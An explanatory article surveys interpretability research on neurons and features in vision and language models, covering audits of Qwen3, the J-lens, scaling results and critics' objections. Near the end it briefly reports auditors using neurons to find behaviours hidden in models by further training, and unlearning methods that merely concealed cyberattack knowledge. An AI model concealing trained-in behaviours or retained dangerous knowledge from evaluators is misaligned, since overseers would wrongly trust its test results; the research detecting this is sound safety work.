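The comparison covers only the last layer, and only what the autoencoders captured there. The dictionaries explained 72% of the variation in activations for ViT-B and 90% for SigLIP, so ViT-B's dictionary may have left out more of its difficult features. Colin and colleagues reply that ViT-S and ViT-B had almost equal reconstruction quality but quite different "where" scores. They also trained a second dictionary for each model. When they counted only the features that reappeared in it, no model's "where" score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

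Predicting where a feature will be active also doesn't require knowing how the network computes it. Someone could point to every dog's ear without knowing which earlier features the ear detector depends on.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) addresses both limits by labelling 6,600 autoencoder features from every layer of a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP. All three models had similar types of feature, with colours and lines mostly in early layers and objects in later ones. The supervised model's second layer contained detectors for curves at different angles, like those in InceptionV1.

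The researchers then built circuits by working backwards from the class score and keeping the most influential features in each layer. They measured how much of the score a circuit preserved:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the class score, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 8, the circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. Average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes was 94.1% for the supervised model, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP.

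The supervised model therefore did better on a measure that involves no guessing. But the three models barely differed on a second measure. When the researchers disabled a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its later features fell by about 54% in each model. The method also skips the details of attention, so it shows which features affect which others but doesn't fully explain how.

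### More clear neurons, but a smaller share

Colin and colleagues tested models of nearly the same size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They looked for Rosetta neurons, which respond similarly in independently trained models. They ran the same pictures through two models and paired two neurons if each was the other's closest match.

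The number of Rosetta neurons, $R$, followed

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the number of neurons in the model, $c$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by 60%. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. A selective neuron is not always easy to explain, but this pattern could help explain the earlier results, because a larger model can contain more neurons that are clear than a small one and still do worse when researchers pick neurons at random. The Rosetta neuron findings are also better evidence for universal features than the early examples from the Circuits project, though they concern matching responses, not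 matching circuits.

### Neurons for a subject in any form

More capable models can also learn new kinds of feature. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing, which goes beyond the usual progression from shapes to objects.

One of these neurons responds to spiders, Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1 hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text. In 2005, neuroscientists reported similar cells in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

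The Spider-Man neuron responds to a spider, a man in costume and the printed word "spider", which share a subject but look nothing alike, so it would count as polysemantic if judged by appearance alone. The captions that CLIP learned from often depend on cultural knowledge, such as who a politician is. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that this is why the vision half of CLIP developed counterparts to the topics that language models learn from text.

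All the CLIP models that Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees, and over 90% of those with the strongest activations were related to him. The neuron responded more weakly to people close to him, such as Mike Pence. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one.

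These abstract neurons were often easy to name. In a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. They judged by their own inspection, a looser standard than the guessing tasks. Still, the 2023 study also found that later layers were easier to predict than early ones in both of its CLIP networks, so abstract features are not necessarily hard to understand.

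Identifying what these neurons respond to can reveal faults in the model. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that one neuron responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and that activating it can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Another neuron links the Middle East with terrorism. But the named neurons do not explain everything CLIP can do. CLIP can often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city" that would explain this ability.

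## How much of a large language model can now be explained?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each of its neurons outputs one activation per token, instead of one per position in an image. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total, from which the model calculates its prediction.

### The first attempts

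In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then try to predict each neuron's activations from its description alone. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Later that year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with only one layer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A person rated how well they could explain individual neurons and features from a sparse autoencoder, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the features typically scored 12. Many researchers concluded that they should study dictionaries of features instead of neurons.

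Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic then used such features to trace single answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced the fully connected blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoder features, as Ding and colleagues later did with vision transformers. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

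In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders, after simple classifiers trained on a model's ordinary activations had detected harmful requests better than classifiers trained on autoencoder features. By December the team had also turned away from what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, call "ambitious reverse-engineering". It now tries to solve specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI directly.

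Other researchers went back to studying neurons, and in late 2025 they found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects.

### One main job per pole

Many recent language models calculate a neuron's activation $a$ from two weighted sums of the running total, $g$ and $u$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

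The first sum works as a gate. If $g$ is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when $u$ is 2 and −5.7 when $u$ is −2. If $g$ is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the activation stays close to zero for either value of $u$. When the gate is open, the neuron can add its fixed list of numbers to the running total or subtract it. It may add for one kind of text and subtract for another, so Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles.

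In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the last group contains between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

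Such percentages are only rough, as one neuron illustrates. It responds to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations also include stories about other voyages and about steam engines. The auditing tool listed several unrelated functions for this neuron, partly because the tool used only the text before each activation, while the neuron often activated just before the word "boat". In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the strong activations did not look like arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall score only because early readers wanted a number.

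The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this counts as one function or two is a matter of judgement.

The 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 come from different tests, so the rise does not measure progress. OpenAI's test required a description to predict a neuron's activations, while the audit required only that the things that activate a pole belong together, which is easier to satisfy. The models and the describers also changed.

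Plausible descriptions need a comparison too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper warns that interpretability methods can likewise give plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing each explanation against definite alternatives. The audit's 90% is therefore informative only to the extent that random directions in the same model would score lower.

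### Can a description predict what the neuron does?

Tigges and colleagues set stricter tests in November 2026, using another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the fully connected blocks consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. They switched off different neurons for different tokens, so the result does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. An average can also hide damage to a rare skill, just as removing one bed neuron hardly changed a scene classifier's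 overall accuracy but ruined its recognition of youth hostels.

They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method avoids some arguments about whether two topics are related, because it groups activations by the part they play in the computation.

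Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, so it cannot detect descriptions that are too broad. "Places in the American West" would probably pass for the Colorado neuron, just as "animal" passes for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

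In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. Their score is in effect

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{predicted}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

where each $L$ is a loss and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss that any replacement could reach. If switching the neuron off raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the predicted activations bring it down to 2.027, the recovery is 73%, which is the figure they report. A vague description would do badly here, because it could not give the right value for each token. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

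These descriptions are most precise for strong activations, which are also the activations people predicted best in image classifiers. Tigges and colleagues add that the extremes matter because the neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things and still have a single function if it has the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model output "John" in answer to two prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

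To read a neuron's effect, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens. *J-space, open models*, an article that Elie produced mostly with an AI model, explains how it works. Someone nudges the running total at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages the result over many texts. This gives a grid of numbers $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. If $w$ is a neuron's fixed list of numbers and $U$ is the grid that converts the final running total into scores for tokens, the neuron's typical effect on those scores is

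$$a\,U J_\ell\, w$$

If $U J_\ell w$ is −0.5 for "John" and 0.1 for "Mary", an activation of −4 raises the score for "John" by 2 and lowers that for "Mary" by 0.4. The real John neuron also works through negative activations, because its gate opens only when its activation is negative.

Since $w$ never changes, a neuron whose $w$ mixed two unrelated concepts would add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers, which many researchers had expected to be difficult.

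Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. To explain how a model recalls a fact, a researcher therefore has to study a whole group of neurons, but can probably make sense of most of them.

The J-lens shows only the part of a neuron's effect that appears in the scores for tokens. The researcher Pranav Viswanath quotes an Anthropic paper as reporting that the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In his own experiments on a larger Llama model, he found that activity the J-lens does not account for also affected what the model did. An output that looks like one concept through the J-lens could therefore also contain something it doesn't show.

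Linsefors expects features to overlap in the running total but not in the neurons, and gives another reason to think that neurons are fairly clean. VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into working parts, found fewer parts than neurons in the fully connected blocks. If those blocks packed many features into few neurons, one would expect more parts than neurons. The argument depends on VPD finding most of the parts that matter.

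### Larger models use more neurons at once

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

The number needed is the share of neurons that must stay on multiplied by the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 neurons to about 1.3 million, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in all four families of ordinary models, the ones that do not use experts:

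| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

At an hour per neuron, a person would need 143 working years to study the 286,000 neurons behind one token. Most questions about a model involve far fewer neurons. The circuit for verbs, for example, has about 100. The test also keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, and some of these may have little effect on the answer. A better way of choosing neurons might lower all these numbers without changing the trend.

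The 92.2% result also looks less impressive for the model as a whole, because Tigges and colleagues left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

An expert's neurons may also look cleaner because the router sends the expert only tokens of one kind, leaving the neurons little else to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

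### What the critics said

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026. Four days later MIT Technology Review reported the reactions of several researchers, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

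Potts had earlier defended interpretability against its critics. "Hunch" was a fair word in October, since Cammarata himself had offered a working hypothesis and preliminary audits. The November papers support part of that hypothesis with measurements that did not exist when Potts replied. His other objection is harder to answer. If neurons are readable, researchers can skip training a dictionary, but they still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of neurons do together.

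Jim Manzon reported in the *International Business Times UK* that Nanda also thought Cammarata had stretched the word "readable" too far. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already decided to judge its work by whether it helps with practical problems, which a percentage of labelled neurons does not show.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* comes closer to Nanda's standard. In it, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything new, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were also about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour.

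Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks from a model. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. This result is more useful than a high share of readable neurons, because a company that relied on a low test score after such training could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

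Hilton's objection reflects what his organisation wants from an explanation. His colleague Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, describes one version of its plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Researchers would track structure as it forms in the model during training and use it to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. They would then train the model to lower that estimate.

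Ordinary testing cannot estimate the probability of very rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a test of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. The estimate would have to come from analyzing the learned algorithm, without any example of the failure. Accurate descriptions of individual neurons would not be enough, because they do not give the probability that a dangerous combination of neurons will be active together.

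### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's figure is a share of neuron poles that seem to have one main function, while Hilton's is a share of a model's inner workings. The two figures are compatible because knowing what each part responds to is only a small step towards knowing what the parts do together.

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is an extreme case, because each of its 3,510 transistors is a simple switch. A person could describe all of them correctly and still have no idea how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Neuron descriptions are far more informative than "switch", but they also leave out most of the explanation. A description of a Texas neuron does not show which weights make the neuron active when someone mentions Dallas, or how its output leads to "Austin". The description also leaves out attention, which moves information from one token to another.

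Small gaps multiply when an explanation depends on many neurons. Suppose that people correctly understand each neuron with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. They would then understand every neuron in a chain of ten about 35% of the time. For a chain of 88 neurons, the figure is

$$0.9^{88} \approx 0.00009$$

or just under 0.01%. This is not how Hilton arrived at his number, and the sum is too pessimistic in one way, since an explanation with a few gaps can still be useful. But it shows that a high score for single neurons is compatible with a very low score for complete computations.

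The two figures also concern different models, since Cammarata's audits cover open models, while Hilton was writing about the most capable ones, many of which only their makers can inspect. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the techniques would.

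There is still dispute over how much easier the readable neurons make the rest of the work. Cammarata expects researchers, helped by large numbers of AI agents, to study circuits much faster now that they can start from the neurons themselves. The 2025 traces of single answers are a reason for caution. They also started from features that people could mostly read, but they still gave no satisfying explanation for three quarters of the prompts.
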